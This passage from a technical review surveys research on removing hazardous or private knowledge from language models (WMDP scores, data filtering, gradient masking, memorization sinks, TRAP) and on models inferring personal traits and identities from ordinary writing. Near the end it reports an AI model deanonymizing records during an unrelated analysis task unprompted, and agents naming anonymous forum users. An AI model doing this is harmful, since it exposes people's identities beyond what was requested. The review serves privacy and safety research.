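| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They also trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the edited models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance.

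Later results make the scores harder to interpret. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* lowers Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent without changing the model's parameters. Yoon and colleagues point out that later work recovered much of the knowledge that methods of this kind had suppressed.

A model that merely lacks hazardous knowledge may not score very low. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right. A model that had learned no virology but was good at multiple-choice tests could score well above 29 percent. The edited models seem to have been unable to make sense of the questions at all.

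### Leaving the subject out of training

The most direct way to get a model that never saw S_full is to train one from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with extra instructional and specialist text.

They filtered the data in two stages. First, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected as hazardous biology. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which cleared more than 90 percent of documents without further review. They then used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples that included documents labeled by experts, to select which flagged documents to discard.

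The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter discarded every suspect document without using the classifier, removing 8.4 percent of documents from the main phase and 9.4 percent from the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5.0 percent. The classifier thus cleared nearly half of the suspect documents in that phase, which roughly indicates how much harmless science a word list alone can discard. Running the classifier added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

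To limit lucky guesses, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models edited after training. The edited models' lower scores would be expected if editing disrupts a model's handling of the questions as well as its knowledge.

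The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as the edited models in the comparison. Unlike the filtered models, the edited models regained hazardous knowledge even after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text.

Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject, but not its ability to read about it. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when they could see the summary. The researchers note that someone who can find the paper could also read it without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. They also suggest that a company could take advantage of this weakness by keeping dual-use papers in a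 separate database and letting its model consult them only for trusted users.

Editing the filtered models as well made them worse at using such summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. Adding documents with false information about the subject didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what biology questions tend to look like.

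The main uncertainty is whether the results apply to much more capable models. The researchers stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the original biology questions, only slightly better than always choosing the longest answer. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology and chemistry that the filter left in.

### Damage to neighboring knowledge

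A filter discards some harmless documents, and editing a finished model can also remove harmless knowledge. After Li and colleagues edited Zephyr, it still did well on college biology and computer science, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. These losses barely affected the overall MMLU score. If each of the 57 subjects counts equally, losing 30 points in each of two subjects lowers the average by about 1 point.

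Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and security texts to protect this knowledge, but their method worked better with unrelated encyclopedia articles. The biology and security texts tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. TOFU showed the same entanglement between fictitious authors, but here it affects knowledge that doctors and security engineers need.

Researchers can measure the damage precisely in image classifiers, which are a simpler case. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a network to sort small pictures into 20 broad groups, such as fish, each made up of five kinds. They tried to make it forget aquarium fish while still recognizing the other four kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on new pictures for their own method and three others they tested.

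| | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the data to keep | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE removed nearly all of the model's ability to recognize fish. But average accuracy on the 99 kinds of picture the model was supposed to still recognize fell only from about 85 to 79 percent, so the average would again have hidden most of the damage.

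Cheng and colleagues avoid this by working in two stages. They first make the network fail on aquarium fish while holding its performance on unrelated pictures steady. They then retrain it on the other fish, but allow only changes that barely affect its average error on aquarium fish and on unrelated pictures. The network could still keep the same average by getting some aquarium fish right and others even more badly wrong, so they also keep the whole spread of errors close to what it was. Without this extra condition, accuracy on aquarium fish rose again, to 14 percent.

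The result is impressive, but it depends on knowing in advance which neighbors to protect. The method also did worse on a harder task with photographs of faces, where accuracy on the target group fell only to 25 percent and accuracy on the closest group fell from 90 to 75 percent. And 2.3 percent is probably lower than a network retrained without aquarium fish would score, because a network that had seen other kinds of fish would probably still call many of them fish. Cheng and colleagues say they want the network to fail on the forget set as much as possible, which is a different goal from matching a retrained network.

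### Harmful and harmless uses of one subject

Harmful and harmless knowledge may belong to the same subject. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a test around 68 concepts with both kinds of use, such as cybersecurity, encryption and chemical synthesis. The test has 2,583 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless answer about the same concept. The researchers fine-tuned models on both halves, then used four methods to remove the harmful half from the models.

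Another language model graded the results from 0 to 1, judging how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. Subtracting the first grade from the second gives a separation score, which is best when it is high. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Harmful | Helpful | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
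| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals of harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harmful behavior but also more than 60 percent of the helpfulness. RMU preserved more of the helpfulness but left more of the harmful behavior. The model that had never trained on the harmful half did far better than either, so the two uses of a concept are separable, at least in this dataset. The editing methods couldn't separate them as well once the model had learned both. RMU improved with model size, from a separation of 0.26 on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 on one with 32 billion.

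The experiment probably makes separation easier than it would be in practice. One language model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the harmless ones, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. Kale and Harris also left out subjects such as bioterrorism, where even asking for information may be a sign of harmful intent.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) used these pairs to try to prevent the damage. The method records a model's activations on the harmless questions and finds the directions in which they vary most. It then allows only parameter changes that have no effect along these directions. In the layers Ronchetti chose, this protected 95 percent of the variation using only about 8 percent of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room for removing hazardous knowledge.

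On IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, one version of the method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 52.4 to 32.3 percent. The model still responded to 99.8 percent of the harmless questions, but that figure counts any response other than a refusal, so it doesn't show whether the answers were still correct.

On Qwen3.5 4B the result was the opposite. The share of harmful questions that the model answered fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, while its cybersecurity score barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The model had become more likely to refuse but had lost little of its cybersecurity knowledge. Ronchetti reports that general knowledge fell in every case where the hazard score fell substantially.

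### Removing a single scientific claim

Removing one claim at a time might do less damage than removing a whole subject. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained models to forget the answers to one set, and then tested them on the other. A model that had really lost a claim should fail on both sets.

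After removal, the model usually failed only on the questions used for removal. In a test with 170 computer science claims, the OLMo 3 7B model's accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent on those questions, but only from 89 to 88 percent on other questions about the same claims. The model had learned to avoid certain answers but still knew the claims.

In some tests with Llama 3 8B, forgetting did spread to the second set. After one method removed medical claims, accuracy fell from 72 to 27 percent on the questions used for removal and from 56 to 15 percent on the others. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65 to 47 percent. Another method, applied to the computer science claims, reduced Llama's accuracy on claims from related papers that the originals cited from 86 to 65 percent. Paul and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones trained without the papers, so we can't say how much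 of the loss was unavoidable. Still, there seems to be no clear point at which removal of a scientific claim could stop, since other claims support it or follow from it.

### How much chemistry to remove

Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous, and Yoon and colleagues argue that this decision makes the task fundamentally different from deleting data. A developer who wants a model to forget how to help with bombs must decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. That choice can't be settled from the training data. It depends on a policy about what the model should do, and another company could reasonably choose a different policy.

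They would therefore not call such tasks "machine unlearning." They classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression and RMU as obfuscation, because RMU makes a model unreliable on a subject without making it resemble a model never trained on it. Training a model to refuse is a third category, and replacing one fact with another is a fourth. They regard all of these as useful, and they would accept a label such as "behavior unlearning" if researchers stated the exact guarantee and what they compared the model with.

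Triantafillou and colleagues keep the word "unlearning" for removing a concept. They think a reference model can define that goal too, as long as someone can say which documents belong to S_full.

Suppose a developer puts only explicit instructions for making chemical weapons in S_full. A model trained without them would still know general chemistry, and a capable one might work out some of the missing steps. An edited model that could work out the same steps would be a complete success by Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, but a failure under a policy that the model must not help anyone make a chemical weapon.

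Now suppose the developer expands the set to be removed to include every document about toxic compounds and how to make them. The reference model would be safer, but it would also lack much of what pharmacists and poison-control doctors need to know. An edited model that lost all of this would again match its reference perfectly, but the loss would be damage under a policy that the model should help doctors.

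Yoon and colleagues therefore seem to be right that a developer can't use a reference model to decide how much chemistry to remove, only to check how well that decision was carried out. Triantafillou and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a sample of documents doesn't determine a concept by itself and that in practice nobody may be able to list all of S_full. They also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, from their definition because these may come from so many different examples that no natural set exists. Chemical reasoning is probably more like detecting edges than recognizing circles.

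But under a policy without a reference model, developers can't tell necessary losses from avoidable ones. If an edited model can no longer answer a question about pesticide safety, the loss might be an unavoidable result of the policy or a fault in the editing method. Kale and Harris could tell that their methods were at fault only because they had also trained a model on the harmless half. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst-separated concepts for two of the four methods on Llama.

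Li and colleagues faced this choice in 2024. They wrote chemistry questions to measure what models knew, but didn't try to remove the knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. A reference model could have helped them find out. O'Brien and colleagues' word list and expert labels amount to a policy for biology. The documents selected this way serve as S_full, and a model trained without them can be used to measure how much general ability is lost under the policy. A developer could do the same for chemistry by training several small models under narrower and broader policies and measuring how much ordinary chemistry each one lost.

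Filtering out hazardous documents only works if someone can label them before training starts. Methods that confine a subject to chosen parameters, which a developer can later switch off, also need labeled documents.

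## Separate parameters for memorized text and shared knowledge

A developer could make knowledge easier to remove by controlling where the model stores it during training. If one known group of parameters held everything that might later need to be removed, the developer could delete that group and keep the rest. The training method needs a signal for assigning text to parameters, such as a topic label or the number of times a document repeats, and that signal in effect defines what counts as shared knowledge.

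### Confining a subject to chosen neurons

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed masks that block or weaken some of these changes, depending on the example. For example, a developer might let stories about forests change only certain neurons, the small units that make up a layer. The model still uses all its neurons to make predictions.

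Their simplest test used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the pictures. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't separate the digits this way. When the researchers trained an ordinary network on only one set of digits, its 32 numbers also captured the other set well.

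They then trained a 28-million-parameter language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the ones that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20 percent of the data. They added neurons to some layers, directed learning from those stories toward the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. A few more training steps on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this worked better than filtering out the labeled ones.

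The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. In a larger model, they confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the many numbers that pass between layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had confined only "California". Once a model stores part of a subject in one place, it seems to store what it learns from related text there too. What it learns from an unlabeled forest story can therefore still go partly into the right neurons, whereas if a filter misses the story, the model learns from it as usual.

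### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved some neurons and attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) throughout the model and divided the training documents into three groups.

| Documents | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that can change |
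|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | Only the ordinary ones |
| Unlabeled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The model should still work without them because its training on the second group already left them out.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, reserving one in 32 attention heads and 64 of every 2,048 neurons for it. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled. Even a little unlabeled Spanish quickly undid the effect of filtering, while masking became less effective more slowly. However, the masked model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one.

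The researchers also measured leakage, meaning how much the ordinary parameters learned from unlabeled Spanish. Leakage fell consistently as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest model they tested is far smaller than a commercial model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology knowledge, using labels from an imperfect classifier. They compared masking with a filter that discarded only biology articles and a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At the same performance on other subjects, masking left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent, measured in computation.

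The removal was also hard to reverse. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to ordinary performance on the subject. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 million with the weaker filter and 92 million with the stricter one, so by this test, deleting the reserved parameters was about as thorough as leaving biology out of training. A model edited with RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, needed only 13 million.

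A similar technique can move knowledge that a model has already learned. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Training on hazardous text updates only certain target experts, while general text updates only the other experts and can't be routed to the target ones. The parameters the experts share stay frozen. The hazardous knowledge in the other experts should then fade because training no longer reinforces it.

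All of these methods separate knowledge by topic, so they suit hazardous knowledge better than personal secrets. A developer who could label every page that contains a private phone number could delete the numbers instead. Absorption might direct some unlabeled phone numbers to the same neurons as labeled ones, but it probably wouldn't do the same for a sentence about Alice's divorce.

### Forcing repeated text into its own neurons

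Repetition can be used to decide which parameters a document changes, without topic labels. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried letting repeated documents change only a set of "memorization" neurons and all other documents change only the rest.

It failed in two ways. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons could no longer learn from repeated stories, which also teach grammar and vocabulary. Deleting the memorization neurons also made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. These neurons had been active while the model learned from other text, so the rest of the model had adapted to them. Shilov and colleagues switch off the reserved parameters for some documents, which probably helps prevent this.

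Another option is to train a model normally, then find and delete the neurons that store memorized text. Ghosal and colleagues tested two existing methods for doing this. They trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One method worked very well on the random strings but much less well on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing random strings did.

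The researchers explain this by distinguishing two ways for a model to memorize a sequence. In a **disentangled** solution, the model stores the sequence using features used only for that sequence, so a developer could remove the memorized sequence without affecting predictions about other text. In an **entangled** solution, the model stores the sequence by adjusting features it also uses for general language.

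In a simplified linear network, training on natural text provably does not arrive at the disentangled solution. Training in this network finds the parameters with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. Suppose memorizing a sequence means raising one output by 6. A single new parameter of 6, attached to a feature unique to the sequence, adds 36 to the sum. If six general features are equally active and their parameters are close to zero, raising each parameter by 1 has the same effect and adds only about 6. Spreading the memory over shared features therefore gives a smaller sum. The proof depends on several assumptions, such as small parameters for general knowledge, so it explains the experiment but does not show that large language models must behave the same way.

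### Memorization that depends on reasoning

A different kind of experiment also suggests that memorization and general skill share mechanisms. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the sums. No rule produces the wrong answers, so a model can learn them only by memorizing them.

The model learned to add before it memorized the wrong answers. About 4,000 steps into training, it answered nearly all of the mislabeled sums correctly, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to give the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. Even then, it seemed to work out the right answer before giving the wrong one. The researchers translated the model's activity after each layer into a predicted first digit. One layer before the last, the prediction was the correct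 digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, it was almost always the memorized digit.

In another task, models learned facts such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on, then answered questions that combined two facts. Some of the training questions had wrong answers. A model could memorize a wrong answer by linking it directly to the question, without identifying the mentor. But when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity, its recall of the wrong answers also got substantially worse, though its correct reasoning declined more.

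In tracing experiments, the components needed for reasoning appeared to be a subset of those needed for recalling wrong answers. A developer might therefore be able to remove the components used only for recalling wrong answers and keep the reasoning. But in the addition task, the model had stored the wrong answers by slightly shifting the activity of neurons it already used, so deleting whole neurons would probably be too crude.

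These results come from tiny models and problems whose answers the model can compute. A model can't compute a phone number, so storing one may depend less on general skills. That would fit Ghosal and colleagues' finding that random strings are easier to remove than stories. If so, phone numbers may be among the easier secrets to separate, and private facts in ordinary prose among the harder ones.

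### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' own method lets most neurons learn from every document. In their first experiments, 70 percent of the neurons in the relevant part of each layer were shared and active for every document. The other 30 percent formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each document has an identifier that determines which 30 percent of the pool it uses, and this selection stays the same each time the document appears. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, about 2,870 are shared, and each document uses about 370 of the 1,230 in the pool. There are far fewer sinks than documents, so their sets overlap.

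Repeated text collects in the sinks because other documents overwrite them less often. When a model trains on a story, it learns general patterns and details specific to that story. Other stories reinforce the general patterns but tend to erase the details, which the model learns again when the story returns. If 1,000 other documents come in between, all of them can overwrite the details in the shared neurons, but only about 300 can overwrite those in a typical sink. When the story returns, its sinks switch on again and the model still predicts it fairly well. The remaining error is small, so training adds little about the story to the shared neurons.

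After training, the researchers delete the whole pool of sinks. In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, the resulting model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one that had never seen the repeated stories. Ordinary training had reduced the prediction error on the repeated stories almost to zero. Deleting the sinks raised it to about 66 percent of the error of a model that hadn't memorized them, so about a third of the reduction remained.

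The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, with a small number of repeated children's stories. An ordinary model's error on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones, and deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap. On new stories, the models did as well as or better than models that had seen each story only once, so the developer keeps the general benefit of the repeated text.

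An attacker might still recover a particular passage even if the method closes half of a gap in average error, and Ghosal and colleagues leave tests of adversarial extraction to future work. The method also depends on recognizing repeats. In the larger experiments, software calculated each document's identifier from its exact tokens, so changing one word could give a copy a different set of sinks. In a smaller experiment, the method still worked when up to 10 percent of the repeats had the wrong identifier, but it was much less effective at 50 percent. With this method, the reworded biographies from the Hubble experiments would presumably have ended up mostly in the shared neurons.

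Memorized text here therefore means text that recurs in the same document. "Paris" stays in the shared neurons because it appears in many different documents, but a company card number that appears in 300 different emails stays there for the same reason.

### A small model with a large memory bank

Researchers at Apple separate rare knowledge for the opposite reason, because they want to keep it. A phone has little fast memory, and most facts are irrelevant to any one question. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a small "anchor" model, which is always in use, with a large bank of extra parameters. The phone loads only a small part of this bank at a time.

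The signal is the document's topic, which software determines without human labels. The software converts each of 3.2 billion documents into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content, then groups similar documents into 16 clusters. It splits each cluster into 16 smaller ones and repeats this until there are four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the finest. A cluster can have its own block of memory parameters. A page about a chemical element might use a block for science, one for chemistry and one for metals.

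In the main example, the anchor has 160 million parameters and the bank has 4.6 billion, spread over the first three levels. Each document uses one block from each level, about 18 million parameters in total. Training on that document changes only the anchor and those three blocks, leaving more than 99 percent of the bank untouched. As with the sinks, unrelated documents don't overwrite what a block has stored. Training the anchor and bank together takes less than 1.7 times as much computation as training the anchor alone.

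Extra parameters could improve a model even if they had nothing to do with the topic. To check this, the researchers trained a generic block of the same size to use in place of the three topic blocks. The table gives average scores on tests of common knowledge, such as reading comprehension, and of specific knowledge, such as trivia.

| Anchor model | Common, generic block | Common, topic blocks | Specific, generic block | Specific, topic blocks |
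|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The topic blocks added around 4 points on tests of specific knowledge and less than 1 point on tests of common knowledge, which suggests that they mainly store rare facts. This grouping is rough, since the specific-knowledge tests include HellaSwag, which requires few rare facts. The result was clearer on a narrower test, which covered the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training data. The ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17 percent of the time, and the version with memories was right 83 percent, though some of this gain may come from its longer training.

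Pouransari and colleagues suggest that a data owner could delete or restrict the memories that match their data. When they blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent. So the facts were largely stored in the matching memories, where an operator could control access to them.

But this control works on whole topics rather than on one person's information. The finest level in the 160-million-parameter example has 4,096 clusters, so each contains about 780,000 documents on average. Deleting a block to remove one person's phone number would also delete facts learned from the other documents in that cluster. The number might still remain in the model, because training on each document also changes the anchor and the blocks at the other two levels.

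### Comparing two halves of the data

TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed for fine-tuning, doesn't store secrets separately. It tries to prevent the model from learning them, by comparing the model with a reference trained on the other half of the data. For each token, the model's advantage is

> advantage = log(probability from the model) − log(probability from the reference)

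If the advantage is below a threshold, training continues as usual. If it is above, the method multiplies that token's effect on training by 1 − w, where w is a weight the developer chooses. A weight of 0.5 halves the effect, a weight of 1 removes it, and a weight of 2 reverses it, which pushes the model away from the token.

If the threshold is 0.05 and every digit of a seven-digit phone number stays within it, the model can make the number at most e^0.35, or about 1.4, times as likely as the reference does. A number with a 1 in 10 million chance under the reference would still be almost impossible to guess. But TRAP penalizes crossing the threshold without ruling it out, so unlike differential privacy, it provides no formal guarantee.

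A common precaution against memorization is to stop training when predictions on new data stop improving, but this protects rare secrets badly. The researchers built a set of 2,000 job applicants' files, 20 of which asked for the applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that wasn't in the file. A model trained on only those 20 files had nothing general to learn, and the rule stopped training after one pass. When a model trained on all 2,000 files, the other 1,980 kept its average predictions improving for about ten passes, which gave it more time to memorize the 20 numbers.

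The table shows results from this mixed set for a model with 160 million parameters. The memorization score is 0 if an attacker can't tell secrets that were in the training data from secrets that weren't, and 1 if the attacker always can.

| Training | Prediction error on new files | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | close to 1 |
| TRAP, w = 2 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 256 | 0.019 | 0.51 |
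| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The untrained model scored 0.11, and with only 20 secrets, scores near 0.1 are indistinguishable. TRAP protected secrets about as well as the stricter private model, with one-twentieth of its error. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that the error is lower because clipping and noise in private training affect any example with a large gradient, whether it contains a secret or a difficult general pattern, while TRAP affects only what the other half of the data can't explain.

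When the reference was the original model from before fine-tuning, the penalty fell on everything the task was meant to teach, and the new model became less useful while still memorizing secrets. A reference trained on the other half of the data avoids this, but the finished model then learns from only half.

A secret that appears in several records can escape the penalty, because it may land in both halves of the data. If five records contain the same number and the researchers split the data at random, the number has a 15 in 16 chance of landing in both halves. A developer who knows which records belong to the same person could keep them in one half, but a privacy guarantee for whole users requires that same knowledge.

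### Which signals would catch a secret stated once?

None of the papers introducing these methods tested them on all the kinds of facts that matter for privacy, but how each method works suggests how it would handle them.

| Signal | Phone number on one page | Card number in 300 different emails | Hamlet's zip code on one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label (gradient masking) | Removed only if someone labels such pages | Removed only if someone labels the emails | Kept, unless its topic has a label |
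| Exact repetition (memorization sinks) | Not reliably separated | Kept in shared neurons | Not reliably separated |
| Automatic topic cluster (memory bank) | Partly in topic blocks | Partly in topic blocks, perhaps several | Partly in topic blocks |
| Advantage over the other half (TRAP) | Suppressed | Mostly missed | Suppressed |

Memorization sinks are poorly suited to a secret stated once. The page with the phone number has its own sinks, but they need repeated training on the page to keep the number out of the shared neurons, and the model sees the page only once. Later training may well overwrite the number, but the method doesn't ensure this. If twenty websites had exact copies of the page with the zip code, the sinks would collect the zip code and the developer would delete it, although it is harmless and may be useful.

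Of the four, only TRAP seems likely to act reliably on a unique secret without labels. It would treat the zip code the same way, because neither number can be predicted from the other half of the data. This difficulty underlies Feldman's theorem about rare examples. A better reference model can't resolve it, because the two numbers are equally hard to predict but differ in who might be harmed.

The methods differ in how a mistake can be corrected. TRAP keeps the model from learning the zip code, and deleting the sinks destroys whatever they hold, so in either case the only remedy is to train on the fact again. A memory bank keeps its blocks, so if an operator restricts one because it might contain private details and later finds that people need the zip codes in it, the operator can make it available again.

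## Guessing personal facts from ordinary writing

A model can work out facts about a person even if its parameters contain none of that person's records. In one example, GPT-4 read an online comment complaining about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a hook turn. The comment named no city, but GPT-4 concluded that its writer lived in Melbourne, because this traffic maneuver is particularly common there. GPT-4 could infer this without any record of the writer by combining the comment with a general fact about Melbourne's roads.

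### What Reddit comments gave away

The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early and broad test of this ability. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Some users had practically stated the answers, while others had left only hints.

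Staab and colleagues had no verified answers, so they wrote their own by reading the profiles, which took about 112 hours. They used the 1,066 answers they were reasonably sure of as the key. GPT-4's first guess matched the key 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (98 percent) and worst on income (63 percent). The researchers estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times as fast as a person and cost a hundredth as much.

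The people who wrote the answer key could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in harder cases, while the models saw only the comments. Because the models were scored against these people's answers, they could never outscore them, and a mistake that both made counted as correct. The 85.5 percent therefore measures agreement with careful readers rather than accuracy. In a separate test with labels from a research competition, GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90 percent of 1,900 Twitter users.

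GPT-4 might have memorized some of the Reddit comments in training. The researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 longer comments, and the models could continue almost none of them, apart from well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text. This test only rules out word-for-word memorization. An experiment with census data on foreign-born New Yorkers provides better evidence that GPT-4 used general patterns. Given a person's area, income and citizenship status, GPT-4 guessed their birthplace almost as well as a classifier trained on about 100,000 census records.

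In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users who had given their age and sex in labels attached to their accounts. They removed comments that directly disclosed either one, then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, guess both from the rest of each user's comment history. Checked against the labels, 92 percent of the guesses were right.

The researchers' own method was less accurate, at 85 percent, but it traced each guess to particular comments, typically about 3 percent of a user's total. Given only those comments, the model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number chosen at random. A few comments seem to reveal a lot, although the rest of a long history adds clues.

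### From characteristics to names

A few correct guesses can nearly identify someone. Suppose a model infers that a writer lives in a city of 5 million people, is a woman (half the residents), belongs to a certain five-year age group (7 percent), works as a nurse (1 percent) and lives in a certain district (0.5 percent). If these traits are independent, only about nine people fit. One more detail, such as an unusual hobby, could single her out.

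In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how often models can identify the person behind an anonymized account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of them (67 percent) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

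In a larger test, a system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The researchers set its confidence threshold so that 99 percent of its matches were correct. At this setting, the system found the right account for 45.1 percent of the profiles, while a method adapted from an older attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1 percent.

These users had linked their accounts openly, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, report a much lower rate for 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymized and published. They found matches that passed their checks for 43 people, or 3.4 percent, but couldn't confirm them against known identities. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), software that compared chats with AI models could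 recognize 50 to 75 percent of about 30 coding users in at least one conversation, but at most 10 percent of users in a larger, general collection.

A model can't name a person from general patterns in language alone, because those patterns don't connect a life story to a particular name. The name has to come from a search, other material the model receives, or its training data. To distinguish these sources, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, with their names removed. The five best of 15 model setups each named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Without web search, three models still named 15 to 28 percent, so they must have learned about those people in training.

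A model may not need such memory to link two sets of records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and two slightly altered ratings by one of them. GPT-5 picked the right user 79 percent of the time without web access, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older method and 53 percent for Claude 4.5. In another experiment, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although it was given an ordinary analysis task with no request to identify anyone.

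### Why private training and deletion don't help

Differential privacy limits only how much any single training record can influence a model. If the training data contains no records from the Melbourne commenter, the guarantee holds however accurate the model's guess is. Even if the comment was in the training data, private training would preserve the link between hook turns and Melbourne, because many other documents support it.

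Deletion fails for a similar reason. There may be nothing about the commenter to delete, and a model retrained without the comment should still guess Melbourne.

Both methods can help when a model names someone from memory, but a search engine can still find pages that a developer deleted from the training data.

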